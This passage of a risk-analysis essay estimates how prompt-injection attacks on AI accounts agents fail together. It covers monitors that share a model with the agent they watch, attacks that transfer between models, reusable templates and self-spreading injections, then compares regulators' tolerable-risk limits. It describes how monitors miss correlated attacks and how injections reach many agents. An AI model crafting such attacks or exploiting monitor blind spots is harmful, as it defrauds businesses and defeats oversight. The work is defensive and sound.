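An analyst who followed Swain and Guttmann's advice would assume high dependence between an agent and a monitor built on the same model, because the two have the same training and read the same email within seconds of each other. Another of the handbook's tax examples suggests that dependence could be complete. If a customer gives an accountant a false but believable record of expenses, the accountant cannot discover this by doing the arithmetic carefully. A monitor that sees only the fraudster's email and the proposed change is in much the same position, whichever model it runs on. To detect the fraud, it needs other evidence, such as the log of calls to the supplier.

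There is some evidence that models are poor at catching mistakes they would make themselves. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark other models' written answers to difficult questions without an answer key. They also measured how similar each pair of models was, using a score of this form:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

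The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. Without this correction, accurate models would look similar just because they both get most questions right. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model scored 51%.

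*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes the mechanism, in which a judge accepts a wrong answer as right because it would have given the same answer. Marking exam answers is different from spotting fraud, and a developer can train a monitor specifically to recognise injections, so these results do not give a value for *a*.

A firm can measure the dependence instead. Suppose that 200 test injections fool the agent and the monitor misses 60 of them, although it misses only 10% of injections in general. If w is the number that fooled the agent, m the number that also passed the monitor, and k the monitor's general miss rate, Yang and Park's estimate is

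a = (m − w × k) / (w × (1 − k)) = (60 − 20) / 180 = 0.22

This falls between moderate and high dependence. To calculate its own risk, the firm needs only the 60 in 200, which already includes the dependence.

Anthropic's programming tests of Claude Fable 5.1 allow a rough version of this calculation. With either attacker, the safeguards missed between a fifth and a quarter of the attacks that would have worked without them. Estimating how much of that miss rate is due to dependence also requires knowing how often the safeguards miss attacks that the model resists anyway.

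### From two checks to ten thousand agents

Swain and Guttmann also describe a technician who calibrates three sensors with the same test equipment. They put the chance that the technician sets up the equipment incorrectly, which would throw off all three calibrations, at 1%. They judged that nine technicians in ten would become suspicious when the second sensor also seemed to need adjusting, which leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance that all three sensors are wrong. If each calibration had an independent 1% chance of error, that chance would be one in a million.

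Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It matters especially in nuclear plants, which rely on duplicate pumps, valves and sensors for safety. If one design fault or maintenance error can disable all the duplicates, they give much less protection than they would if they failed independently.

The beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming introduced in 1975 for nuclear risk studies, is a simple way to put a number on this. Each component has a total failure probability Q. A share of it, β, comes from causes that disable every component in the group, and the rest comes from causes that strike one component at a time. The chance that all n components fail is roughly

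β × Q + ((1 − β) × Q)^n

If two pumps each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. If β is 10%, meaning that 10% of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, then both fail about 11 times in 10,000, and nearly all of those failures come from the shared cause. With two more pumps, all four would still fail about 10 times in 10,000, because the shared cause would disable them all.

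PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a guidance page for reliability software users, describes the beta-factor model as the most basic common-cause model because it assumes that a common cause always disables the whole group. The alpha-factor model assigns a separate probability to each possible number of components failing together. The Idaho National Laboratory (INL) reports that the NRC's plant risk models use the alpha-factor model.

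Suppose a software company has sold its accounts agent to 10,000 offices, a fraudster sends them all the same email containing false bank details, and each agent has a 1% chance of accepting the details. If the failures are independent, about 100 agents will accept them, and the number will nearly always be between 80 and 120. If the agents share every weakness, there is a 99% chance that none of them accepts the details and a 1% chance that all 10,000 do.

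| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that all 10,000 fail | Usual number of failures otherwise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Practically none | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 100 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 0 | 100 |

The average is the same in every row, but the company's risk differs. Suppose it has to compensate each office that fails with $20,000, and has set aside $10 million, enough for 500 offices. With independent failures, each fraudulent email costs about $2 million, which the company can budget for. With a fully shared weakness, most emails cost nothing, but one in a hundred costs $200 million. After 20 different fraudulent emails, a company with the shared weakness has an 18% chance of having lost far more than it can pay, even though every agent in both fleets meets a 1% limit on its own failure rate.

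A real fleet will lie somewhere between these extremes, because a model's response to the same text varies from run to run. Claude Fable 5.1's browser failures implied a correlation of at least 0.2 between runs of the same scenario. The correction for repeated tests also works for a fleet, and at that correlation it gives

10,000 / (1 + 9,999 × 0.2) ≈ 5

The share of offices that fail would therefore be as unpredictable as if there were only five independent agents. For example, one email in 20 might fool a fifth of the fleet, about 2,000 offices, while the other 19 fool none. The actual correlation is probably lower, because the offices have different system prompts, suppliers and mail.

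But a fraudster who tests 20 emails on one copy of the agent can discard the 19 that fail and send the one that works to every office. The 1% average is then a poor predictor of the losses from that email.

### Attacks that carry over between models

Offices that buy agents from different developers may still see them fail together, because an attack that works on one model can also work on others. After the Gray Swan competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, choosing up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, on all 13 competing models and two others. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, the most susceptible model, and 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant.

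How often an attack worked on other models depended on which model it had originally broken. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. For attacks that had broken Sonnet 4.5, the range was 12% to 69%. Attacks that had broken the weakest models seldom worked on stronger ones. Of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5, although they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models.

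Only 44 attacks in the set had broken Opus 4.5, so even the 44% transfer rate is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 59%. The attacks also came from a limited number of scenarios, which makes the estimate less certain. Many attacks failed on a rerun against the same model they had broken, so the realistic maximum for transfer was below 100%. Compared with those reruns, the better attacks' success rate fell surprisingly little against a new target.

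Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit a more fundamental weakness in how language models follow instructions. A simpler explanation, that some attacks are stronger than others, would produce much the same pattern. An attack strong enough to break Opus 4.5 would usually break a weaker model, and one just strong enough to break Qwen3 VL would fail on Opus 4.5. Contestants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which would raise the transfer rates.

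Under either explanation, a buyer who chooses a more resistant agent avoids many attacks that fraudsters wrote for weaker products, but an attack that defeats that agent is likely to work on many others too. For the same reason, a firm should be cautious about using a cheaper, weaker model to monitor a strong agent, unless tests show that the monitor catches the attacks that fool the agent.

Some attacks also worked in many different situations. The researchers grouped successful attacks with nearly identical wording and found five groups that had each worked in at least three scenarios. The largest, one contestant's 63 near-copies, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. The group with the next widest reach worked in eight scenarios and against five models. Successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when contestants discovered templates of this kind. A fraudster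 with such a template does not need to write a new attack for each type of office, though success in a scenario does not mean that the template worked there every time.

Attacks also transferred at high rates in an earlier Gray Swan competition. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reported transfer rates of 15% to 50%, depending on the model. Zou also worked on the later contest, and both contests used the same platform, so their results are not fully independent.

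### Mistakes that models have in common

Models from different developers also make similar mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

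Agreeing more often than random choice would predict is weak evidence that models share weaknesses, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract independent people too. That does not explain as easily why agreement was higher for models from the same company or with the same basic architecture, and also for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. If injections follow the same pattern, newer agents will fail less often, but an injection that works on one will be more likely to work on others.

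*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three companies' models on 568 questions and found that their errors had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. This is weaker evidence because even forecasters who worked separately would show some correlation, since an unexpected event makes every well-informed forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Programs developed separately can still fail on the same inputs. Safety-critical systems sometimes run several programs, written by different teams for the same job, and take a majority vote. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 such programs, written independently to one specification, on a million inputs. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs were difficult for all the programmers to handle.

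Language models have much more in common than those programs did, including large amounts of training text from the public internet. The experiments on exam questions and student programs cannot provide a value of β for injections, but they are all evidence against assuming that β is zero.

### Buying from more than one developer

Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan argued in 2021 that firms can all end up worse off by adopting the same hiring algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what each firm used before. Accounts offices could face a similar problem if each sensibly chose the agent with the lowest failure rate, because fraudsters would then have only one product to study.

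Kim and colleagues simulated the hiring case with real CVs and language models. Twenty firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Some of that gap is legitimate, since a poorly qualified applicant should expect many rejections. Two of the researchers have argued elsewhere that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because those who receive offers have more choice. Offices that lose money to the same fraudster get no such benefit.

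Using several products helps less if attacks transfer between them. Suppose half the offices in the fleet of 10,000 with a fully shared weakness switch to a second product that also fails 1% of the time. If the two products' weaknesses are unrelated, all 10,000 offices fail for only one email in 10,000. If an email that fools one product has a 50% chance of fooling the other, as the transfer results suggest is possible, all the offices fail for one email in 200, which is half the original rate of one in 100. There is also a 1% chance that only one half of the fleet fails, so the average stays at 100 failures per email.

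The second product also has to be about as good as the first. If it failed 5% of the time, the average number of failures would rise from 100 to 300. Transfer rates varied widely between models, so a firm could easily do more harm than good by adding a weaker product for variety.

### Injections that pass from one agent to another

The fraudster may not need to email every office, because an injection could also make an agent send the same text to other agents, as a computer worm copies itself between machines. Dziemian and colleagues cite 2024 research on such self-propagating attacks.

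The arithmetic of epidemics gives a rough idea of when this would become serious. If each compromised agent writes to c others, and each of those has a chance s of failing, then each compromised agent produces c × s new victims on average. The attack tends to die out if this number is below 1 and can grow rapidly if it is above 1.

Suppose each accounts agent can email 50 suppliers and customers who also use agents. If each recipient's agent has an independent 1% chance of failing, a compromised agent spreads the attack to an average of 0.5 others, and the attack would reach about two agents in all, including the first. But if the injected text exploits a shared weakness and works half the time, each compromised agent spreads it to an average of 25 others. Three rounds of emails could then compromise more than 10,000 agents if no contacts overlapped, though real contacts do overlap, which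 would slow the spread.

The two fleets could have the same 1% failure rate on random attacks. They differ in the chance that an email that has worked on one agent will also work on the next. A firm can also reduce c. For example, an accounts agent cannot easily pass on the fraudster's text if it can write only to addresses already on file and only with fixed templates.

### Staff also share weaknesses

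People's failures are not independent either. Clerks in one firm have the same training, forms and managers, and one email can reach them all. At UC San Diego Health, click rates on phishing emails varied widely with the story in the email, so the story is a common cause of failures among staff.

Nevertheless, fewer than a third of recipients clicked even the most effective email there, the vacation notice. The spread of click rates between emails implies a correlation of at most 0.18 between two employees who receive the same email, and probably much less. For Fable 5.1's browser failures, the correlation between runs was at least 0.2. The tests were too different for a precise comparison, but people's habits, moods and knowledge of the business vary in ways that copies of one model do not. If 10,000 clerks received the vacation notice, about 3,000 would click, whereas a fully shared weakness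 could make all 10,000 agents fail.

Clerks can also warn each other, sometimes within minutes, though usually only within one firm. A supplier of agents could do better by collecting warnings from all its customers, if the agents report suspicious messages and the customers agree to share the reports.

### Patching every agent at once

One argument for a shared model is that its developer can respond to a new attack by updating a filter or the model itself, and every office benefits the same day. Dziemian and colleagues passed the competition's attacks on to the models' developers so that they could make such updates. Changing how people respond to attacks is much harder, as the weak results of phishing training show.

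Suppose that a fraudulent email fools 10% of clerks, and fraudsters send it to 10,000 clerks every month. If nobody learns from experience, it succeeds 12,000 times in a year. If agents that all share the same weakness replaced the clerks, the email would succeed 10,000 times in the first month and, if a patch then works, never again. That is 2,000 fewer failures over the year, but they all happen in one month, and a supplier or insurer may not survive the losses.

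The benefit also depends on whether the developer acts before the fraudster has finished. If a fraudster plans to email 10,000 offices at a rate of 1,000 a day and the developer blocks the attack after two days, 8,000 offices escape. A fraudster who expects a quick patch can send all 10,000 emails in the first hour. The developer may not hear of the attack for weeks if the agents' messages give no sign of the changed account numbers and the first complaints come from suppliers who have not been paid.

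Patching one attack also doesn't stop the next. Throughout the competition, successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of ideas. A new version of a model can be substantially more resistant and still be vulnerable to old attacks. The attacks collected in the competition worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which was not part of the contest.

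A mistake in a central update reaches every customer. A developer can limit the damage by releasing each update to a small group of offices first, but this leaves the other offices exposed for longer when the update fixes an urgent weakness.

Offices can give the developer more time by delaying the harm. If they all hold the first payment to any new account for a week, an email that fools 10,000 agents in an hour creates 10,000 false records but no immediate losses. If one supplier then gets a confirming call and says it hasn't changed banks, that could alert the developer, and the other offices could correct their records before they pay.

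## How regulators set tolerable rates for accidents and for attacks

A firm that knows how often strangers mislead its agent, and how many offices a single email could hit, must still decide how much of this risk to accept. Safety regulators have made such decisions for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviewed practice in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries, and found three main ways to choose an acceptable level of risk: looking at the risks people already take, copying another industry's limit, and weighing costs against benefits. Most regulators appear to have copied another industry's limit. Nearly all the resulting limits apply to accidents. Deliberate attacks usually come under separate rules, most of which set no numerical limit.

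### Core damage once in 10,000 reactor-years

The best-known figure in American reactor safety is a 1 in 10,000 chance, per year of operation, of an accident that severely damages a reactor's core. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, describes where it came from. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC's advisory committee drafted trial goals, partly by comparing nuclear power with coal. Pollution from a coal plant killed an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. The committee proposed a ceiling of 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output from a nuclear plant, and a goal of fewer than two.

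The committee's goal for a large-scale fuel melt was 1 in 10,000 per year. It expected that nobody could show a much lower rate with great confidence because of complications such as sabotage and earthquakes, so it added a separate limit on large releases of radioactivity after a melt. The accounts office has a similar reason to be wary of very low limits, since it would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to support a claim of 1 in 10,000.

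The Commission that heads the NRC tried out the core-melt figure from 1983 but left it out of its final policy in 1986. The final policy instead says that the chance of prompt death from a reactor accident, for someone living near a plant, should not exceed 0.1% of the chance from all other accidents. A similar rule covers cancer. The NRC has put the risk from other accidents at about 5 in 10,000 a year, which makes the limit about 5 in 10 million a year. The Commission thought this low enough that people living near a plant would have no special concern about it.

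Four years later, *Implementation of the Safety Goals* (Chilk, 1990) recorded the Commission's view that the core-damage figure of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year was "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for rules on accident prevention. A fleet of 100 reactors that exactly met this benchmark would have core damage about once a century. The Commission refused to turn such figures into licensing requirements because risk assessments were too uncertain.

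This calculation of how often the core would suffer damage must include the probability of human error, because in many accident sequences the safety systems work only if operators act correctly. Under NRC guidance on acceptable risk assessments, analysts should calculate human error probabilities for the particular plant and scenario, accounting for any dependence between actions. Peer reviewers then compare the assessment with a national standard, and the NRC has published good practices for the human reliability part.

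The NRC has never set a tolerable rate for the errors themselves. In 1987 its advisory committee suggested objectives for preventing accidents, for containing them and for how well a plant is run, but wrote that the third "remains to be developed". Chilk recorded that all the Commissioners considered good operation vital to safety, but that nobody could quantify it in the same way as the other objectives. Whether an error probability of 1 in 100 is acceptable therefore depends on how good the plant's backups are. The accounts firm could likewise limit the money it is prepared to lose and let the agent's permitted failure rate depend on the checks around it.

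The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now lets applicants for new nuclear plants propose their own risk measures and the levels they will meet, Mondaq reports. They can do this under *Part 53*, an optional licensing framework published in 2026. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a draft guide the NRC released for comment in August, describes acceptable ways to develop these measures and levels.

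### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators set a different limit for each degree of harm. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes the definitions in its guidance to manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The three most serious classes and their customary limits are as follows.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Limit per flight hour |
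|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significant extra work for the crew, possible injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion |

An earlier FAA circular, from 1988, explained that regulators derived such ranges from records of past accidents and dangerous incidents. European guidance on the equivalent rule, AMC 25.1309, gives the arithmetic behind the last row. Serious accidents had happened about once in every million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems had caused roughly a tenth of them, or one in 10 million hours. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

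1 in 1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

The European guidance calls the figure of 100 arbitrary. The rest of the derivation starts from a historical accident rate and the principle that new aircraft should do no worse. Using the clerk's record as a reference rate for the agent follows the same principle.

This system includes no estimate of how often pilots make mistakes. The FAA guidance counts only malfunctions and losses of function as failures, although errors can cause a failure or change its effects. The European guidance treats quantifying crew errors as infeasible. It gives full credit for any task that a crew can realistically be expected to carry out correctly, which amounts to using an error probability of zero in the calculation.

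Regulators review crew tasks by other means, such as asking whether a warning is clear and whether the crew has time to respond. A bad assumption about how crews will respond can have severe consequences. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Congress passed a law in 2020 that led the FAA to put more emphasis on documenting how quickly pilots respond to failures. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2024) offers manufacturers a method for predicting crew errors, but they are not required to use it.

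The FAA also requires designers to assume that any single component will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and to show that the result would not be catastrophic. Two failures count as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Under these rules, an accounts firm would have to assume that somebody will mislead its agent, and it could not count a monitor built on the same model as a second safeguard without evidence that the two fail independently. By contrast, the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, no longer includes the equivalent single-failure requirement in its rules under Part 53. It argues that a full assessment of risk makes the requirement unnecessary.

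### Integrity levels for protective equipment

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, such as the shut-off valve on a chemical tank. It leaves the choice of a tolerable accident rate to the company or its regulator, and provides a way to get from that rate to a limit on the equipment:

permitted failure rate = tolerable accidents per year / dangerous situations per year

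Suppose a tank would overflow once every ten years without protection, and its owner will accept one overflow in 20,000 years. The shut-off system may then fail at most 1 in every 2,000 times it is needed, which puts it in the third of four safety integrity levels.

| Safety integrity level | Failures per demand, for systems that rarely act | Dangerous failures per hour, for systems in frequent or constant use |
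|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

Engineers calculate these rates for random hardware failures, such as a relay that wears out. The standard treats software faults, design mistakes and bad procedures as systematic failures, which recur whenever the same conditions do. Nobody can reliably calculate their probability, so the standard instead requires stricter development methods and more independent assessors at the higher levels.

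A successful injection looks much more like a systematic failure than a random hardware failure such as a worn relay, because the email that defeats one copy of an agent may defeat the others, and replacing the copy does not help. A vendor that tested its agent 3,000 times without a failure could truthfully report a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for those tests, but this would not normally be enough to claim the third integrity level.

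Human error enters the calculation when a person is one of the safeguards. In the process industries, analysts conventionally assume that an operator responding to an alarm will fail at least one time in ten, unless good evidence supports a lower figure. THERP also gives a failure probability of 0.1 for a colleague with a checklist.

### The British doctrine of tolerability

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets two limits on risk and requires companies to keep reducing any risk that falls between them. Its policy document, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), sets the upper limit at an annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. The lower limit is about 1 in a million a year for both groups, and the HSE regards risks below it as broadly acceptable.

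These figures come from risks people already bear. In earlier work behind the policy, the HSE noted that 1 in 1,000 was about the highest risk that any large group of workers ordinarily accepted, in jobs such as mining and deep-sea fishing. The public limit is ten times stricter because people living near a plant did not choose the risk and may gain little from it. At the time, the public limit was close to the average risk of dying on the roads. The lower limit is very small compared with the overall risk of death, which the HSE put at about 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime.

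Between the limits, a company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test goes back to a 1949 British court case about a miner killed when a roadway collapsed. The company can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, which is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a similar rule applied to fraud, and a safeguard costing $6,000 a year would prevent $4,000 in expected losses. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the safeguard, but under ALARP the company would probably have to adopt it, because the cost is only one and a half times the benefit.

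Koessler and colleagues report that critics find the doctrine vague and think it encourages excessive caution and holds back innovation. American nuclear regulators are also moving away from a related principle for radiation exposure. *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports a proposal to delete the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" from the rules while keeping the existing exposure limits. Plants that meet the limits would then lose a reason to keep improving. Having such a reason matters for a firm with an AI agent because the price of a safeguard may fall sharply within a year.

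British limits apply to a person's total risk of death from an activity, whatever the cause, so analysts must include human error. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which took over the HSE's nuclear work, expects operators to carry out human reliability analysis of actions that affect safety, and its inspectors have a guide for reviewing it. The aviation limit can leave out crew error because it covers only failures of the aircraft's systems. If the accounts firm limits the number of successful frauds, it needs failure rates for both the agent and the person who checks its work. If it limits only how often the agent is misled, it can leave out the checker's failure rate, but it will not know how much money it could lose.

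Regulators also treat one large accident as worse than many small ones. The HSE considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years at a single site. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. A company that sells one agent to 10,000 offices could likewise set two limits, one for the failure rate in each office and a stricter one for a single email that defeats the agent in thousands of offices.

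### Rules that describe an attacker

None of these accident rates covers deliberate acts. NRC guidance leaves sabotage and other malevolent acts out of the human failures that analysts must count. The FAA excludes sabotage from the outside events in its calculations and refers manufacturers to separate standards on information security. Risk analysts have long disputed whether anyone can assign a probability to an attacker's choices, and most security rules describe the attacker instead of assigning one.

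American nuclear plants must be able to defeat an attacking force that the NRC defines in its "design basis threat". The public version of the rule describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die and may strike from several directions. They may have vehicle bombs, help from an insider and the ability to attack computers. The agency keeps the number of attackers and details of their weapons secret. The rule requires high assurance that the plant's defences would succeed, but sets no acceptable failure rate.

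The NRC tests each nuclear plant's defences with mock attacks at least once every three years. These can expose a weak fence or a slow response, but there are too few of them to establish a low failure rate. If a plant's guards won 20 exercises in a row, their true defeat rate could still be as high as about 15%, by the rule of three. An accounting firm can run far more tests on its AI agent, so it has less reason to go without a numerical limit on failures.

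IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial control systems in factories and utilities, uses a more detailed scale. It has four security levels, each describing a stronger attacker than the one before.

| Security level | What the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attack by simple means, with few resources, general skills and low motivation |
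| 3 | Sophisticated attack with moderate resources, specialist skills and moderate motivation |
| 4 | Sophisticated attack with extensive resources, specialist skills and high motivation |

These levels run from 1 to 4, like the integrity levels of IEC 61508, but have no failure rates attached. A control system could meet integrity level 3 and have almost no protection against an attacker, so a buyer who asks for "level 3" needs to specify which scale they mean.

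Describing the attacker tells a designer what to defend against without requiring a guess about how often attacks will come. But the IEC 62443 scale would quickly become outdated if it were applied to agents. Google DeepMind's attacking swarm supplied much of the skill and persistence that the standard associates only with specialists. A fraudster with general skills and a subscription to a strong model may soon belong at level 3, which would leave an office that had planned for level 2 underprotected.

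### Fraud limits in European payments

European payment law is an exception, because it sets numerical limits on actual fraud. Under Delegated Regulation 2018/389, customers must normally prove their identity in two ways when they pay online, for example with a password and a code sent to a phone. A payment company may skip this check on a payment that looks low-risk, but only if the company's overall fraud rate is low enough. The permitted rate falls as the payment gets larger.

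| Largest payment without the check | Highest fraud rate, cards | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Companies calculate the rate by dividing the money lost to fraud by the total value of all their remote payments of that type. They include payments that went through the full check and count stolen money even if they later recover it. They must update the rate every quarter. A company that exceeds the limit must tell its regulator, and if it exceeds the limit for two quarters in a row, it must stop using the exemption until the rate is back within the limit.

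Multiplying each payment limit by its fraud rate gives the average loss the rule allows on the largest permitted payment. For credit transfers, this is 1.5 cents at €100 and 2.5 cents at both €250 and €500. For cards, it is 13, 15 and 5 cents at the same limits. The limits for transfers therefore keep the expected loss per payment roughly constant, which is a sensible principle for an accounts office too. To hold the loss to 2.5 cents on a €20,000 invoice, the firm could tolerate one fraud in 800,000 such payments.

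The table stops at €500, so payments above that can't qualify for this exemption at any fraud rate. Businesses that use dedicated payment systems can qualify for another exemption, but they have to satisfy the regulator that their security is equivalent, and the regulation gives no numerical threshold for equivalence.

The limit is a condition for removing a safeguard, and a firm could set the same condition for an AI agent. It might let the agent change small suppliers' bank details without a confirmation call as long as losses stay below a fixed share of payments, and require the call again after two quarters above that share. It would always require the call for large suppliers.

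A payment company's fraud rate also depends on how often criminals try. If they move to a competitor, the rate falls even though the company's defences are no better. The rate therefore measures harm well but resistance to attack poorly. It is useful to large payment companies because they handle enough transactions to see a change within a quarter. An office that receives 20 fraudulent requests a year would learn very little from one quarter, so it also needs deliberate tests.

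The Commission amended the regulation in 2022 without changing these rates. In November 2025, EU lawmakers agreed on the outline of a new Payment Services Regulation, which calls for new technical standards, so the table may eventually change.

### Limits on fake faces and fingerprints

Standards for biometric sign-in set one limit for chance errors and another for attacks. A phone might unlock for a stranger with a similar fingerprint, which is a chance error, or for a thief with a moulded copy of the owner's finger, which is an attack. NIST, the American standards institute, gives figures for both in its *Digital Identity Guidelines*. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that certifies sign-in technology, also gives figures for both.

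| Requirement | Stranger accepted by chance | Fake accepted |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2017 edition | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| FIDO, first version, 2018 | 1 in 10,000 | 20% |
| NIST, 2025 edition | 1 in 10,000 | 7% |

NIST mandates its limits on chance errors but only recommends its limits on fakes. FIDO has lowered its limit on fakes since the first version.

The current NIST edition tolerates a 7% success rate for deliberate fakes, 700 times the rate it tolerates for chance matches. Such a high rate is acceptable partly because NIST restricts how biometrics are used. It allows a biometric only in combination with a physical device, so a thief has to steal the phone as well as copy the fingerprint. The phone must also stop accepting biometrics after five failed attempts, or ten if it has adequate protection against fakes. If each attempt with a fake had an independent 7% chance of success, a thief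 would succeed 30% of the time within five attempts and 52% within ten. A 7% limit would be far too loose for an attacker who could try from anywhere for free, as a fraudster with an email account can.

FIDO's laboratories test several kinds of fake, such as printed photographs and moulded fingerprints, and a product must meet the limit for each kind separately. A phone that stopped every photograph but accepted half of all moulded fingerprints would fail, even with a good average. Separate limits are a better model for agents than an overall attack success rate, because a fraudster will choose whichever type of attack works best. An office could set a limit for each type, such as false bank details, impersonated managers and planted commands, and require the agent to meet them all.

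### The careful and competent driver

Automated driving is the closest legal precedent for holding a machine to a human standard. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that will make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The phrase resembles wording in the criminal law on dangerous driving. The standard is higher than average human performance because it excludes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, all of whom contribute to the average accident rate.

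A United Nations rule for automated lane-keeping, Regulation 157, turns a similar idea into a test. It models a driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. The automated system must avoid every foreseeable collision that this driver could avoid. The comparison applies to each situation separately, so driving unusually well elsewhere does not make up for a crash that a good driver would have prevented.

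EU Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, also gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation for comparable services, based on accident data for cars, buses, coaches and trucks. The regulator converted a human reference rate into a threshold for machines, as the accounts firm might do with its clerk's rate.

The legal standard suggests that the firm should choose a better-than-average clerk as its reference. A careful and competent clerk would call every supplier on the number already on file, and would wait if nobody answered. Anthropic's paid testers let most of the dangerous commands through, so they would not qualify, even if they are typical of real users. Phishing studies do not identify careful people in advance, but the low end of the human range is probably a fairer starting point than the 10% average click rate. At that low end, about 2% of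 hostile messages lead to a harmful act.

The precedent does not cover deliberate attacks. Regulators can estimate how often a dangerous cut-in occurs from ordinary traffic data because other drivers may be careless, but few of them are trying to make the automated car crash, and they do not practise on a copy of it beforehand. A rate derived from road accidents does not measure the risk from someone who paints misleading lane markings. Car makers have to deal with deliberate interference under separate cybersecurity rules.

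### What AI rules require on prompt injection

The most direct legal requirement is in Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which obliges the makers of high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". They must take measures, where appropriate, against attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model produce errors. Such inputs include many prompt injections, although the Article does not use the term. It sets no maximum attack success rate.

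The Act relies on disclosure instead. Under Article 13, the instructions for a high-risk system must describe the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that its maker has tested and that users can expect. A buyer might therefore receive an attack success rate, but the maker would choose the test. An agent that only processes invoices would probably not count as high-risk, since the Act reserves that category for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure.

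The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting standards to support the Act, including one on cybersecurity, prEN 18282. Once the EU has formally recognised such a standard, companies that follow it can be legally presumed to comply. If Europe ever adopts a common test for injection, it will probably appear in these standards. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in late 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most stand-alone systems.

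American guidance is voluntary. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* asks organisations to define how much risk they will tolerate, but sets no level itself. NIST's 2025 classification of attacks on AI describes indirect prompt injection in detail, but sets no limit either. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked the public for advice on securing agents, an earlier stage than setting a threshold.

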